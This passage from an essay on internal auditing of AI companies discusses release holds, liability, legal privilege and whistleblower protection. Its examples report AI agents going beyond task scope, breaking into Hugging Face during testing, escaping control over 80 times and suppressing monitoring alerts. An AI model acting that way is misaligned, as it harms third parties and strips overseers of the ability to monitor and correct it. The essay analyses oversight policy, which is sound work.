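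The strongest power an auditor could have is to block a release. Apollo wants audits to prevent companies from deploying systems in ways that auditors judge too risky, and the most ambitious reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe would make a company delay certain actions until it complied. For an internal auditor, a veto has serious drawbacks. She would be making decisions she is supposed to check. She would also have to weigh the model's dangers against its benefits, which is a different skill from checking whether a test works. And if every serious finding stopped a release, she would be under great pressure to call fewer of them serious.

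A hold that the board can lift would avoid most of these problems. If an auditor reports a serious fault, the release waits until managers fix the fault or the board committee votes to go ahead and records its reasons. This could still fail with a weak board, though a director who has to sign those reasons will probably read the report first.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can stop a release without an auditor's veto. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. ITPro reports that the new agent had gone beyond the scope of its tasks.

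The decision is good evidence that an internal finding can stop a product a company wants to sell, but it's weaker evidence for internal audit. Testing a model before release is first- or second-line work, and managers could have decided the other way without anyone outside knowing what the tests had found. OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be careful because its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. Without such a recent incident, the same result might not have stopped the release. A company can also withdraw a promise to stop, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

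A power to block releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. An auditor's hold would therefore have to cover risky tests and internal use as well. This broader hold would disrupt more of a company's work, since companies run far more experiments than they release models.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

When nobody inside a company stops a danger in time, a government may act afterward. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had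 chosen to test models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment.

California claims that OpenAI broke a state law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

Bonta also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents he mentions as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000. A court could count violations differently, and the orders and lost profits could cost OpenAI far more.

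OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told US media that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). He also said in a statement to the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on any of the claims.

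### Whether liability makes companies act

Bonta's case draws heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He also cites its October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. An auditor would want any company to record such facts, but a lawyer at another AI company could read the complaint and advise staff to record less.

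In another lawsuit against OpenAI this year, Florida claims that the company suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). A written warning that managers ignored would be the best evidence a state could find for such a claim.

Some invented figures show how liability can push a company either way. Tarnfield's managers suspect a hole in their monitoring that would cost $8 million to repair, and they put the chance that it leads to an attack on another company at 2%. If nobody has reported the hole, they expect a court to award $300 million after an attack, so doing nothing has an expected cost of $6 million, which is less than the repair. If an auditor reported it and they ignored the report, they expect the court to award $900 million, so doing nothing has an expected cost of $18 million, which is more than the repair.

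Once the report is on file, the repair is clearly worth $8 million. Before the audit, though, Tarnfield's cheapest choice is not to have one. It would have a reason to be audited only if a court were as hard on a company that had avoided finding out as on one that knew, or if the law required the audit, as Illinois will from 2028. Liability therefore seems to work better alongside a duty to audit than on its own.

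Legal action is also slow. The FTC filed its complaint against Equifax in July 2019, about four years after the internal audit. A manager who put off the repairs in 2015 could reasonably have expected to have left the company by then.

States can at least stop a company from destroying its existing written records, though they can't recover a finding that an auditor gave only by phone. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to keep everything relating to the Hugging Face intrusion. Forkast reports that the demand covered safety policies and testing procedures, and that OpenAI could face sanctions for failing to preserve them.

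### Legal privilege and whistleblowers

Legal privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. Supporters argue that people investigate more honestly when an opponent can't use their conclusions against them. But outsiders learn less as a result. Bruun & Hjejle had to leave privileged information out of the public report on Danske Bank, so its readers can't tell what else the bank knew.

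An AI company might try to make every safety audit privileged by having a lawyer commission it. In the United States this would give only limited protection, because privilege covers what people tell their lawyers and not the underlying facts. A court could still make an engineer testify that the monitoring missed 18 of 60 attacks. Courts are also sceptical of privilege claims for reports that a company would have ordered anyway. In 2020, a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, partly for that reason.

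Privilege can also hinder repairs. Lawyers protect it by limiting who reads a report, so the engineers who have to fix the fault may never see it. It would be better to keep two documents. The ordinary audit report would give the facts, the rating and the deadline to everyone who needs them, and a separate privileged memo would discuss whether the company had broken the law.

Whistleblower protection makes it riskier for a company to leave faults unrecorded, because an employee who knows about one can report it anyway. Ballard Spahr's *Danske Bank Money Laundering Scandal* describes how limited such protection was in Europe when the scandal broke. The EU adopted stronger rules in 2019. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and this would probably cover an internal auditor of safety work. It also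 requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally.

Danske's whistleblower reached the right people on the first day, but the bank lost track of some of the allegations as departments passed them on. An audit committee could prevent this by keeping the original list in the whistleblower's own words and closing each item only after someone outside the accused department has investigated it.
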